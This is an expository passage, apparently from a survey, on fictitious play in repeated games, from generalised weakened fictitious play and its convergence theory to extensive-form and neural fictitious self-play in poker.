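A different tie-breaking rule would not help. As Fudenberg and Levine (1995) point out in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, an opponent can predict any deterministic rule and choose the reply that is worst for the learner. To guarantee low regret against every opponent, a learner must therefore randomise at least some of the time. James Hannan and David Blackwell designed the first randomised rules with this guarantee in the 1950s.

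Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, showed that with a small change to fictitious play, the player earns nearly as much in the long run as the best single action would have, whatever the opponent does. The player chooses actions at random, giving higher probabilities to those that do better against the opponent's past actions. In matching pennies, if the opponent has shown heads and tails equally often, this amounts to tossing a fair coin, which the opponent can't predict. If the opponent has shown tails more often, the player leans towards tails. The opponent can then profit by showing heads, but this makes the record more even. Fudenberg and Levine also proved that ordinary fictitious play has the same guarantee if it switches actions infrequently.

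This guarantee is modest. If an opponent alternates between heads and tails, the best single action wins only half the time, so a player can meet the guarantee without noticing the pattern. *Conditional Universal Consistency* therefore has the player keep separate records for different situations, such as rounds that follow heads and rounds that follow tails, and apply the randomised rule within each. The player then does almost as well as if it had known the frequencies in each record from the start, provided the number of records grows slowly enough.

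### Steering a learner

Outside zero-sum games, even a learner with low regret can be at a disadvantage. In *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021) study a player who knows both players' payoffs and faces an opponent who uses fictitious play. In their example, the informed player chooses a row and the opponent chooses a column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
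|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **Down** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both use fictitious play, they settle on up and left, where the informed player earns 6. Always choosing down moves the opponent to right and raises this to 7. But the informed player can do much better by repeating one round of up and five of down. This keeps middle among the opponent's best responses, and if the opponent breaks ties in the informed player's favor, the informed player averages (10 + 5 × 15)/6 ≈ 14.17. The opponent's payoff falls from 10 to 7.83.

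Randomising the reply would not prevent this. Middle is the best column against that mixture, or against one with slightly more up, so any learner with low regret will eventually choose it most of the time. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) cites a general result by Deng and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can always earn at least as much as by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond. In a zero-sum game, committing first earns no more than the value of the game, so a no-regret learner is much less exploitable there.

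### Losses during learning and weakness afterwards

In a zero-sum game, regret and exploitability have an exact relationship. Let $u$ be the row player's average payoff over $n$ rounds. The row player's regret per round is $\max_i (A\bar q_n)_i - u$, and the column player's is $u - \min_j (\bar p_n A)_j$. When the two are added, $u$ cancels:

$$\frac{\text{row player's regret} + \text{column player's regret}}{n} = E(\bar p_n, \bar q_n).$$

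If both players have low regret, their average strategies must therefore be hard to exploit. But average strategies can also be hard to exploit when one player has high regret, because the other player's regret can be negative. In the matching pennies example, the fictitious player's regret is 1 per round. The opponent wins 1 per round, but repeating any single action would have done no better than break even, so the opponent's regret is −1 per round. The two regrets add up to an exploitability of zero, even though the fictitious player has lost every round.

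Exploitability matters for a program that trains in private and then plays its average strategy, while regret matters for one that keeps using fictitious play against real opponents. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) describes a variant in which players gradually move away from the best-response rule so that the strategies they play, as well as their average strategies, approach equilibrium.

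## 2000 to 2006: generalised weakened fictitious play

The convergence proofs so far assume that players know the opponent's average strategy exactly and can find an exact best response to it. With a payoff matrix, this takes a few additions and a search for the largest number. In a game as large as no-limit poker, neither is possible. A program can only approximate the average, and it can train to find a good reply without knowing whether a better one exists. These errors may not be harmless even if they are small, because the late switches in rock-paper-scissors are also small and they slow convergence from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt n$.

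In *A Weakened Form of Fictitious Play in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (2000), Van der Genugten took the first step towards allowing errors in players' replies. The motive was that fictitious play needs little computer storage, which makes it attractive for large games, but converges slowly. In the weakened form, a reply only has to be close to the best one, and the permitted error shrinks over time. According to Leslie's lecture slides *Generalised weakened fictitious play and random belief learning* (2010), such errors can speed up convergence. But Van der Genugten's proof covered only two-player zero-sum games, a step size of $1/n$ and a narrow range of error schedules. Leslie and Collins removed all three restrictions in *Generalised weakened fictitious play* (2006).

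### The definition

A generalised weakened fictitious play process is any sequence of strategies that follows the update

$$\sigma_{n+1} = (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n + \alpha_{n+1}\,(b_{n+1} + M_{n+1}).$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Condition | In ordinary fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_n$ | All players' strategies after $n$ rounds | None | The average strategies |
| $\alpha_n$ | Step size | Falls to 0, but the steps add up to infinity | $1/n$ |
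| $\varepsilon_n$ | The most a reply may fall short of the best possible payoff | Falls to 0 | 0 |
| $b_{n+1}$ | Replies to $\sigma_n$, each within $\varepsilon_n$ of the best | None | Exact best responses |
| $M_n$ | Noise | Averages out | 0 |

The condition on the noise is that, for every fixed length $T$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_k \left\{ \Big\| \sum_{i=n}^{k-1} \alpha_{i+1} M_{i+1} \Big\| \;:\; \sum_{i=n}^{k-1}\alpha_i \le T \right\} = 0 .$$

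Over any stretch of rounds whose step sizes add up to at most $T$, the sum of the noise, weighted by step size, must approach zero as the stretch starts later. The noise in a single round can stay large, as long as it cancels out over many rounds.

With a step size of 1 and no errors or noise, the update replaces the old strategy with a best response to it. This is iterated best response, the idealised form of naive self-play. With a step size of $1/n$, every past action keeps equal weight, and the update is ordinary fictitious play. The two procedures differ only in how far they move towards each best response.

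The error $\varepsilon_n$ can arise because a player has not searched long enough for the best reply, has the wrong payoffs, or has an inaccurate record of the opponent's play, which shifts the estimated payoffs. If each action's estimated payoff is within $\delta$ of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best action. A proof that allows for $\varepsilon_n$ covers all three cases, so it was useful for poker programs like those in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*.

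### If the steps shrink too fast, or the errors don't shrink

Suppose the step size is $1/(n+1)^2$, which falls so quickly that the steps add up to less than 1. A player who starts with rock keeps 3/4 of that starting strategy after one round, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. The share falls towards 1/2 but never below it, so the player can't reach the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where rock has a share of 1/3. Requiring the steps to add up to infinity prevents this, because the starting strategy's share then shrinks towards zero.

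If the reply error stays at 0.1, players can stop short of equilibrium. Against a mixture of 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, the best response is paper, which earns 0.1. The mixture earns 0 against itself, so it counts as a reply within 0.1 of the best. Two players who both use it may therefore keep using it forever, with an exploitability of 0.2.

Noise that is consistently biased in one direction is just as harmful. If a faulty program records every second action as rock, whatever the player chose, rock's recorded share can't settle below one half. A more common kind of noise comes from sampling, when a player draws an action at random from a mixed reply and only that action is recorded. The difference between the action and the probabilities is large in every round but averages to zero, so it cancels out if the steps shrink fast enough.

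Leslie and Collins require the step size to shrink faster than $1/\log n$ for this kind of noise. To see why, suppose a player tosses a fair coin repeatedly and updates the record with a step of $1/\ln n$. In $n$ tosses, the longest run of heads is typically about $1.44 \ln n$ tosses long. Such a run moves the record about three quarters of the way to "always heads", and such runs keep occurring however long play continues. With a step of $1/\sqrt n$ or $1/n$, a run of that length eventually barely moves the record.

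### If the step size stays fixed

A program that keeps an exponential moving average, a common way to save memory, uses the same step size $a$ in every round. Suppose two players do this in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, both starting with rock and replying exactly. Their strategies always end up in a loop:

| Step size | Rounds in a row for each action | Exploitability during the loop |
|---|---|---|
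| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 to 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.076 to 0.085 |

The first row shows naive self-play. Smaller steps make the loop tighter, but every player keeps cycling. Even a player who started almost exactly at the equilibrium would leave it, because the next step towards a single action moves the strategy a distance proportional to $a$.

Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017), in *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, proved that this happens at every fixed step size. Unless play stays exactly at the equilibrium, it ends up in a band around it. The distance from the equilibrium to the band's outer edge shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt a$, so halving it takes a step a quarter as large. Bednarik and Hofbauer consider a fixed step a better match than the continuous version for many experiments in which people play rock-paper-scissors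 and keep oscillating around the equilibrium.

The band always contains a stable loop that spends one round on each action, and longer loops appear as the step size falls. Gaivão and Peixe (2019) proved in *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics...* that almost every starting point leads to one of these loops. They also found an exact formula for the number of loops, which gives five for a step size of 0.1, with lengths of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 rounds, and 17 for a step size of 0.01. The starting point determines which loop the players enter. With a step size of 0.1, the longest loop has an exploitability of up to 0.42, compared with 0.07 for the shortest.

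The step size must therefore keep falling for the players to reach equilibrium. The almost greedy method of Markakis and Santorinaios never takes a step smaller than a fixed minimum, so Leslie and Collins's theorem doesn't cover it.

### Following the continuous version

Leslie and Collins compare the process with the continuous version of fictitious play, in which strategies move steadily towards best responses:

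$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} \in b(\sigma) - \sigma .$$

This is called the best-response differential inclusion. It gives a set of permitted directions of movement at each point, rather than the single direction a differential equation gives, because a player may have several equally good replies.

The comparison relies on a theorem in Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin's *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (2005). Stochastic approximation is the study of procedures that take many noisy steps of shrinking size. The proof starts by treating each step size as an amount of time. Round $n$ lasts $\alpha_n$ units, and joining the strategies of successive rounds with straight lines turns the sequence into a continuous path. The step sizes add up to infinity, so the path never ends.

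Late in the process, a stretch of this path lasting, say, ten units of time contains a huge number of tiny steps. The strategies hardly change within a round, the noise over the stretch adds up to almost nothing, and the replies are almost exact. The path therefore stays close to some solution of the differential inclusion for the whole stretch, and the distance between them shrinks to zero for later and later stretches.

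When two actions are nearly tied, a reply can earn almost as much as the best response and still be a very different strategy. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent has played heads slightly more than half the time. Heads is the only best response for the player who wants to match, but tails earns almost as much, so it is also permitted, even though "always tails" is as far from "always heads" as a strategy can be. In a 2004 preprint of their article, Leslie and Collins argue that near-best replies always lie close to exact ones once the error is small, which isn't true in this case.

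Swenson, Kar and colleagues, including Leslie, gave a more careful argument in *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms* (2016). They proved that a near-best reply is always close to a best response to some nearby strategy. In the example, tails would be the exact best response if the opponent had shown heads slightly less than half the time. This is enough, because Benaïm and colleagues' theorem allows small errors both in the reply and in the strategy the player replies to.

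### Where the process can end up

An approximate path that stays close to a solution for ten units of time may not stay close to it forever. For example, suppose a point always moves clockwise round a circle, except at the top, where it stops. Every exact solution ends at the top. But if tiny errors sometimes push an approximate path just past the top, it goes round again, and this can happen forever.

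Benaïm and colleagues therefore describe the possible end states with a notion that allows for small pushes. A set is chain-recurrent if a point can travel from anywhere in the set to anywhere else in it, or back to where it started, by following solutions inside the set for long stretches with small jumps between them. This must be possible however small the jumps and however long the stretches have to be. In the example, the whole circle is chain-recurrent. (Strictly, the theorem concerns connected sets of this kind, which Benaïm and colleagues call internally chain transitive.)

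Leslie and Collins's main theorem states that, in every finite game, the limit points of a generalised weakened fictitious play process (the strategies it keeps coming back arbitrarily close to) form a set of this kind. Proving convergence in a particular class of games then requires showing that such sets contain only equilibria.

In zero-sum games, it is easy to show that only equilibria, where exploitability is zero, can belong to a chain-recurrent set. Exploitability $V$ follows $dV/dt = -V$ in the continuous version, so each long stretch of a chain multiplies exploitability by a number well below 1, while each jump can add only a tiny amount. If a chain starts at a strategy with positive exploitability and the jumps are small enough, exploitability can never return to its starting value, so the chain can't return to that strategy. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics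 for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, proved convergence of the continuous version for a wider class of zero-sum games with continuous payoffs, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem.

When all players receive the same payoff, the payoff rises in the continuous version until they reach equilibrium. A chain could return to its starting point only if its jumps undid this rise. That might be possible along a line of equilibria whose payoffs varied continuously, with a small jump down at each one. Benaïm and colleagues showed that finite games with a shared payoff have no such continuous range of equilibrium payoffs.

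One of their examples is a game in which two players each choose between two actions, and both earn a point if they choose the same one. The game has three equilibria: two in which the players always agree on one of the actions, and one in which both choose at random. Solutions run from the random equilibrium to each of the others, but no chain of solutions joined by small jumps can lead back to it. Fictitious play must therefore converge to one of the three equilibria.

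Leslie and Collins conclude that in two-player zero-sum games, potential games, and generic games where one player has only two actions, every generalised weakened process gets arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria and stays close. As in Moon's example, the process may not settle on any one equilibrium.

### Giving recent play more weight

Ordinary fictitious play gives the opponent's first action as much weight as the latest one. This would make sense if the opponent never changed strategy, but the opponent is learning too. A larger step size puts more weight on recent play. After 10,000 rounds, a step of $1/\sqrt n$ gives half the total weight to the latest 70 or so rounds, while ordinary fictitious play spreads that half over the latest 5,000.

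Leslie and Collins tried this in matching pennies and plotted one player's estimate of the other's share of heads over 200 rounds. Suppose both players start with heads. With a step of $1/\sqrt n$, each soon alternates between two heads and two tails, and by round 200 the estimated share of heads stays between about 0.46 and 0.54. Under ordinary fictitious play, with ties going to heads, each player shows the same side for more than 30 rounds at a time near the end of the 200 rounds. At round 171, one player has shown heads in 95 rounds, a share of 0.56.

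In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with rock and use this larger step cycle through rock, paper and scissors, one round each, just as naive learners do. But the strategies they update get closer to the equal mixture as the steps shrink. At round 900 the exploitability of these strategies is about 0.023, compared with 0.044 for ordinary fictitious play with the usual tie-breaking rule.

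Leslie and Collins also tried a step of $1/\log(n+2)$. The theorem still applies, because the replies are exact and there is no noise. But after 200 rounds the step is still 0.188, so each new action moves the estimate almost a fifth of the way towards that action, and the plot shows no sign of convergence. After a million rounds the step would still be 0.07. Leslie and Collins suggest that such slowly shrinking steps may be more useful in complex games, but they don't test this.

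### Smoothed replies with a falling temperature

A tiny change in payoffs can switch the best response from one action to another. A smoothed best response, which cautious fictitious play also uses, instead gives every action some probability, with more for actions that have higher payoffs. In the most common version, the probability of action $i$ is proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, where $u_i$ is its payoff and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. All actions are about equally likely at a high temperature, and nearly all the probability goes to the best action as the temperature approaches zero.

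If the temperature never falls, smoothing can leave the players away from equilibrium. In the weighted game, where rock wins 2 from scissors, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. At a temperature of 1, the rest point for two smoothed players is about 37% rock, 39% paper and 24% scissors. Paper earns about 0.13 against this mixture, so exploitability, summed over both players, is about 0.27.

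Leslie and Collins therefore let the temperature fall to zero. With $m$ actions, a smoothed reply at temperature $\tau$ earns at most $\tau \ln m$ less than the best response, so it is an approximate best response whose error falls with the temperature. Players sample their actions from the smoothed reply, and the resulting noise averages out if the step size shrinks faster than $1/\log n$. The players' records of each other's play then converge to equilibrium with probability 1 in the games covered by the theorem.

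Leslie applies the same reasoning to players who don't know their payoffs. They try every combination of actions infinitely often, average the noisy rewards they receive, and reply as if these averages were the true payoffs. As the averages become more accurate, the errors in their replies vanish.

Swenson and colleagues use a version of the theorem for players who can't see everyone's actions and have to pass information through a network. An earlier result required the resulting errors to shrink at some minimum speed, which may be impossible when messages are noisy or connections fail at random. Swenson and colleagues require only that the errors shrink to zero eventually.

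### A learner that sees only its own rewards

In the last of Leslie and Collins's examples, players never see the opponent's actions. They don't know the payoffs and don't need to know they are in a game. Each player only chooses an action and receives a reward.

A player that knew what each action would currently earn on average could move its strategy towards the best action. This would be fictitious play, except that the player would be updating the strategy it actually uses. The players don't know these payoffs, so they have to estimate them from their own rewards. The method is an actor-critic process, in which the "actor" is the current strategy $\pi$ and the "critic" is a list of estimated payoffs $Q$, one for each action.

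After playing action $a$ and receiving reward $R$, the player updates the estimate for that action and then the whole strategy:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,\big(R - Q(a)\big), \qquad \pi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\beta .$$

Here $\beta$ is a smoothed best response based on the estimates. The payoff of an action changes whenever the opponent's strategy changes, so old rewards become misleading. Leslie and Collins deal with this by making $\alpha$ shrink faster than $\lambda$. In their test, $\alpha$ falls roughly as $1/n$, while $\lambda$ falls as $m^{-0.6}$, where $m$ is the number of times the player has used the action. After ten million rounds, the step size for the estimates is roughly a thousand times that for the strategies. The opponent's strategy therefore barely changes while the critic updates its estimates, so they have time to catch up.

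The player must also keep trying every action, or some estimates would go out of date. The temperature therefore has to fall slowly. Leslie and Collins set it to

$$\tau_n = \frac{\max_a Q_n(a) - \min_a Q_n(a)}{\rho \log n},$$

which makes the action with the lowest estimate $n^{-\rho}$ times as likely as the one with the highest. The probability of each action falls towards zero so slowly that the player still uses each one infinitely often.

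Under these conditions the estimates approach the true payoffs, the replies approach best responses, and the process satisfies the definition of generalised weakened fictitious play with probability 1. The strategies that players use therefore converge, whereas in ordinary fictitious play only the averages of past play do.

Leslie and Collins tested the process on this game, with the row player's payoff first:

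| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

The players' best responses are the same as in a suitably chosen zero-sum game, so the theorem applies. In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses heads two thirds of the time and the column player one third of the time. Each player's two actions then earn the same average reward, 2/3, so the rewards don't favour a 2:1 mixture over any other. This makes the game a hard test for players who see only their own rewards, but over ten million rounds the two strategies spiralled in towards the equilibrium.

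The players stay there because each responds to the other. If the row player chooses heads too often, tails becomes the better action for the column player. As the column player moves towards tails, heads earns less for the row player, who then moves back.

The process can be extremely slow. The test used $\rho = 0.1$, and $n^{-0.1}$ is still 0.2 after ten million rounds, so the smoothed reply still gives about 17% to whichever action looks worse, no matter how much worse. This did no harm in the test, where the rarer action has an equilibrium share of one third. But if that share had been 10%, the replies could not have fallen that low until about round 3.5 billion. A larger $\rho$ would help, but with the test's other settings the proof requires it to be below 0.4.

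### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. A reply error of $1/\log n$, which is still 0.07 after a million rounds, satisfies the conditions, and so would an error that shrinks more slowly. Cloud and colleagues later proved a rate for a class of perturbed versions of fictitious play in zero-sum games, but the exponent is the same as in Robinson's bound.

Nor does convergence to equilibrium follow if the errors stop shrinking, as they may when a program has a fixed amount of training time for each reply. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives a bound for this case in two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. If every reply is within $d$ of the best, then after $T$ rounds neither player can gain more than

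$$\frac{T+1}{2T} + \frac{d}{2}$$

by switching away from their average strategy. A persistent error adds only half its size to the bound, but the first term never falls below 1/2, half the full range of payoffs. In a large game it is also hard to tell whether the errors are shrinking, because measuring the error of a reply requires the best response that the program couldn't find in the first place.

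Allowing approximate replies does not guarantee convergence in Shapley's game. Shapley's loop is chain-recurrent, because players following it keep returning to where they were, so the main theorem does not rule out a process that circles it forever. Smaller steps don't help either. Gaivão and Peixe studied versions of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss costs more than a win earns, which are not zero-sum. As the fixed step size approaches zero, play approaches a triangle of fixed size around the equilibrium instead of the equilibrium.

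A better update of the same kind couldn't solve this problem in every game. All the processes that Leslie and Collins study are uncoupled, meaning that no player takes the others' payoffs into account. Leslie and Collins cite a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no uncoupled learning rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in all games.

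## 2015 and 2016: fictitious self-play with learned strategies

Leslie and Collins's theorem allows for approximate replies and noisy averages, but each strategy in it is a list of probabilities, one for each complete plan of play, and no computer could store that list for most card games. In 2015, Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver gave a compact form of fictitious play for such games in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*. They then replaced its exact calculations with machine learning. Wang notes that fictitious play is well suited to machine learning because all it needs from the game is a best response to the current average.

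### Too many plans to list

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so many situations look the same to the player who has to act. Game theorists call a group of such situations an information set. A pure strategy specifies an action for every one of a player's information sets, so the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. With two actions at each of $\ell$ information sets, there are $2^\ell$ pure strategies. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* gives the example of a simplified poker game with 13 information sets and 8,192 pure strategies. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues count 288 information sets and more than $10^{86}$ pure strategies in Leduc poker, which uses only six cards.

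A behavioural strategy is much shorter than a mixed strategy. It gives separate probabilities for the actions at each information set, so Leduc needs 288 lists of at most three numbers. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whatever the opponent does.

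Finding a best response is straightforward in this form, but averaging strategies is harder. To find a best response, a program works backwards from the end of the game. At each information set, it picks the action that earns the most on average, weighting each possible hidden situation by its probability given the cards and the opponent's average strategy.

### Why separate averages go wrong

Suppose a poker player has two plans. The cautious plan bets in the first round 10% of the time and always gives up in the second round if the opponent calls. The aggressive plan always bets in both rounds. The player tosses a coin before each hand to choose a plan, and the opponent always calls the first bet.

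| | Cautious plan | Aggressive plan | Coin toss between plans | Each decision averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets in round 1 | 10% | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Bets again in round 2, after a call | 0% | 100% | 91% | 50% |
| Bets once, then gives up (share of all hands) | 10% | 0% | 5% | 27.5% |

If the player plays 100 hands with each plan, they reach the second decision 10 times with the cautious plan and 100 times with the aggressive one. They bet again only with the aggressive plan, so they do so in 100 of those 110 hands, or 91%. Averaging the two plans' rates at that decision, 0% and 100%, gives 50%. A player who followed that average would bet and then give up more than five times as often.

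The correct average weights each strategy by how often it reaches the decision. Let $x_\pi(u)$ be the product of the probabilities that strategy $\pi$ gives to the player's own actions on the way to information set $u$. The probabilities of the cards and of the opponent's actions don't enter, because they are the same for both strategies. If $\pi$ is the old average, $\beta$ the new reply and $\alpha$ the step size, the new average at $u$ is

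$$\pi(u) + \frac{\alpha\,x_\beta(u)}{(1-\alpha)\,x_\pi(u) + \alpha\,x_\beta(u)}\,\big(\beta(u)-\pi(u)\big).$$

If the cautious plan is the old average, the aggressive plan is the reply and $\alpha = 1/2$, the step at the first decision is 1/2 because both strategies always reach it. At the second decision, the step is $0.5/(0.05 + 0.5) = 10/11$, which gives the 91% in the table. If the reply never reaches an information set, the average there doesn't change.

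Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver call the resulting method full-width extensive-form fictitious play, or XFP. It produces the same outcomes as fictitious play over complete plans, so Leslie and Collins's theorem applies to it. The work in each iteration grows only linearly with the number of game states.

The economists Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth had already tried to define fictitious play decision by decision in *Fictitious Play in Extensive Form Games*, as a model of how players think before a game. If their versions converge, the result is an equilibrium, but in games with hidden information they may never converge. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver compared XFP with a version that uses the same step of $1/(t+1)$ at every information set. In five runs of 400,000 iterations each on Leduc, the equal-step version kept fluctuating, while XFP always ended up much closer to equilibrium.

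Schulze (2023), in *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm*, found a practical flaw in XFP when running it. Rounding errors build up until the probabilities at an information set no longer add up to 1, and in some cases the calculated exploitability was negative. Rescaling the probabilities after every iteration fixes this.

Schulze also argues that separate averages can work if the replies are chosen differently. At each information set, the algorithm picks the action that is best assuming the player follows its own current average for the rest of the hand, and it counts how often each action is best. Taking a small step at every decision has nearly the same effect as mixing in plans that each change a single decision. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so Schulze treats it as noise in a process like Leslie and Collins's.

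The last part of the proof is doubtful because it requires the gains available from changing single decisions to shrink steadily, and they can grow. A player who folds almost every hand gains little by correcting a mistake in the second round, because that decision rarely comes up. After that correction, folding early becomes a mistake, and correcting it gains much more. The algorithm did converge in Schulze's tests on a simplified poker game, so the result may still be true. *Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information* (Castiglione and Arslan, 2025) studies another process that works decision by decision. Each player assumes that the moves at all other information sets, including the player's own, are independent and come from fixed strategies, although everyone is still learning.

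### Learning the reply and the average

XFP has to process every state of the game in every iteration, even the unlikely ones. Fictitious self-play, the other method in the 2015 paper, learns from sampled games instead. It needs only a simulator that deals the cards and applies the rules, and the players don't have to know the rules or each other's strategies.

| Part of fictitious play | How fictitious self-play does it | Condition from the weakened process |
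|---|---|---|
| Best response | Reinforcement learning from games against the opponent's average strategy | The reply's shortfall $\varepsilon_n$ must shrink to zero |
| Average strategy | Supervised learning from the player's own past play | The errors in the updates must cancel out over time |
| Weight of the newest reply | The mix of old and new games in the data | The step size must fall to zero, and the steps must add up to infinity |

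Learning the reply is a standard reinforcement learning problem, because while the opponent's average strategy stays fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, like the deck of cards. The player can use Q-learning, which estimates how much each action will earn if the player makes the best choices afterwards. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one strategy from games played with another, so the program can store old games and reuse them.

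The player learns its average strategy by imitation. It records its actions in complete games and trains itself to predict them. Complete games make the reach weights unnecessary because a strategy that reaches a decision more often supplies more examples of it. In the example above, 100 hands with each plan supply 10 cautious and 100 aggressive examples of the second decision, and a player who imitates all 110 bets again 91% of the time. In the 2015 experiments, the program imitated by counting. For each information set, it added up the weight past replies had given to each action and divided by the total.

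This is accurate only if every reply supplies the same number of games and faces the same opponent. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver relaxed this requirement by having the replies play against the opponent's current average strategy. This concentrates the data on situations that are likely to occur, but it also introduces a bias, which they expected to fade because the average changes more and more slowly.

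Sampling errors in the average fit the theorem's condition on noise, because they cancel over many hands.

### Two memories and a mixture of games

Each player keeps two memories because the two kinds of learning need different data. A player learns a reply from games against the opponent's average strategy and learns its own average strategy from examples of its own replies.

In iteration $k$, the program combines each player's previous average $\pi$ and latest reply $\beta$ into the mixture $\sigma = (1-\eta)\pi + \eta\beta$. With $\eta = 1/k$, $\sigma$ is exactly the updated average. In some games both players use $\sigma$, and in others one player uses $\beta$ against the other's $\sigma$. All these games can go into the reinforcement learning memory because the opponent always uses $\sigma$. When the average is updated incrementally, the player imitates only the games in which it used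 $\beta$.

A limited memory complicates this. In the experiments, the reinforcement learning memory held 40,000 games, and each iteration replaced three of them. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver counted ten iterations as one round of fictitious play, so a round replaced 30 games, or 0.075% of the memory. If the step size is 1/10,000, the opponent's newest reply should make up 0.01% of the memory after the round, so it must make up about 13% of the new games. They therefore set $\eta$ to the step size divided by the share of the memory that a round replaces.

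### How fast an old reply goes stale

The theorem requires replies to get closer and closer to the best response, but the opponent's average strategy changes after every round, so the best response changes too. Learning it from scratch each time would be far too slow. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver proved that a player can keep most of what it has learned.

Suppose a reply earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible against the opponent's old average. The new average behaves like the old one with probability $1-\alpha$ and like the opponent's newest reply with probability $\alpha$. Against the old average the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$, and against the newest reply it is at most $R$, the difference between the highest and lowest average payoffs in the game. After the update, the old reply is therefore within

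$$(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha R \;=\; \varepsilon + \alpha\,(R-\varepsilon)$$

of the best possible. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, so that $R = 2$, and the step size is 1/1,000, a shortfall of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.012.

Training only has to make up this loss and a little more. Suppose a fixed amount of training always removed a tenth of the current shortfall. With a step size of $1/k$, the shortfall would eventually be at most about $9R/k$, which shrinks to zero as the theorem requires. But no one has proved that reinforcement learning on sampled games always removes a fixed share. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver left open whether fictitious self-play is guaranteed to converge with a finite amount of computation per iteration.

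Their experiments tested this case. In each iteration, the program replayed just 30 stored games to improve its reply. It then used a smoothed reply with a temperature of $1/(1+0.02\sqrt{k})$, which falls to 1/3 after 10,000 iterations.

### Leduc and River poker

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver tuned fictitious self-play by hand on six-card Leduc and kept the same settings for every other game. They trained XFP and fictitious self-play for 300 seconds each. XFP was clearly better on six-card Leduc but learned more slowly than fictitious self-play on a 60-card version. The number of card combinations that XFP has to process grows quadratically with the number of cards, whereas the number of information sets grows linearly.

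River poker is the last betting round of Limit Texas Hold'em, played as a separate game. It has about 10 million states but only around 4,000 information sets. One version made every hand equally likely, while the other used an expert player's realistic beliefs about which hands the players would still hold at that point. Under those beliefs, player 1, for example, had one of the 16% most likely hands 99% of the time.

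With the expert's beliefs, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. These figures are totals for both players, in a game where the pot starts at 6. XFP did about equally well with the expert's beliefs and with equally likely hands, because it processes every state regardless of how likely it is. Fictitious self-play's exploitability was more than 40% lower with the expert's beliefs, presumably because it could concentrate its samples on the likelier hands.

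### Neural fictitious self-play

A table of counts can't transfer what it has learned from one hand to a similar one. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables with neural networks and called the method neural fictitious self-play, or NFSP. Each player has a value network $Q$, which estimates what each action will earn, and an average network $\Pi$, which gives the probability of each action. Training goes as follows:

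1. Before each game, the player decides which strategy to use throughout it. With probability $\eta = 0.1$ it uses its reply, which takes the action that $Q$ rates highest, apart from an occasional random action for exploration. Otherwise it uses $\Pi$.
2. After each move, it stores the information state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next information state $s'$ in the reinforcement learning memory. When this memory is full, new data overwrite the oldest.
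3. If the player is using its reply, it also stores $s$ and $a$ in the imitation memory.
4. It trains $\Pi$ on examples from the imitation memory to reduce $-\log \Pi(s,a)$, which makes the stored actions more probable.
5. It trains $Q$ on the other memory to reduce $\big(r + \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$, the squared gap between the estimate and a target. The target adds the reward to the estimated value of the best next action.
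6. Every few hundred updates, it copies $Q$ into $Q'$, the network used for the targets. $Q'$ stays fixed in between, so the targets don't shift with every update.

The choice in step 1 applies to a whole game, so the imitation memory again gets the reach weights right without calculating them.

The imitation memory uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything the player has stored. Once the memory is full at $K$ examples, the program stores the $n$th example with probability $K/n$ and deletes a random old one to make room. In Leduc the memory held 2 million examples. After 20 million arrivals, each example would have a 10% chance of still being there, regardless of when it arrived. All past replies therefore count equally, as they do with a step size of $1/n$.

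The anticipatory parameter $\eta$ sets how often players use their learned replies instead of their average strategies. They need to use both, because they learn replies by playing against average strategies and learn the average strategies by imitating examples of replies. With $\eta = 0.1$, players use the average strategy in 90% of games and collect new examples of replies in the other 10%.

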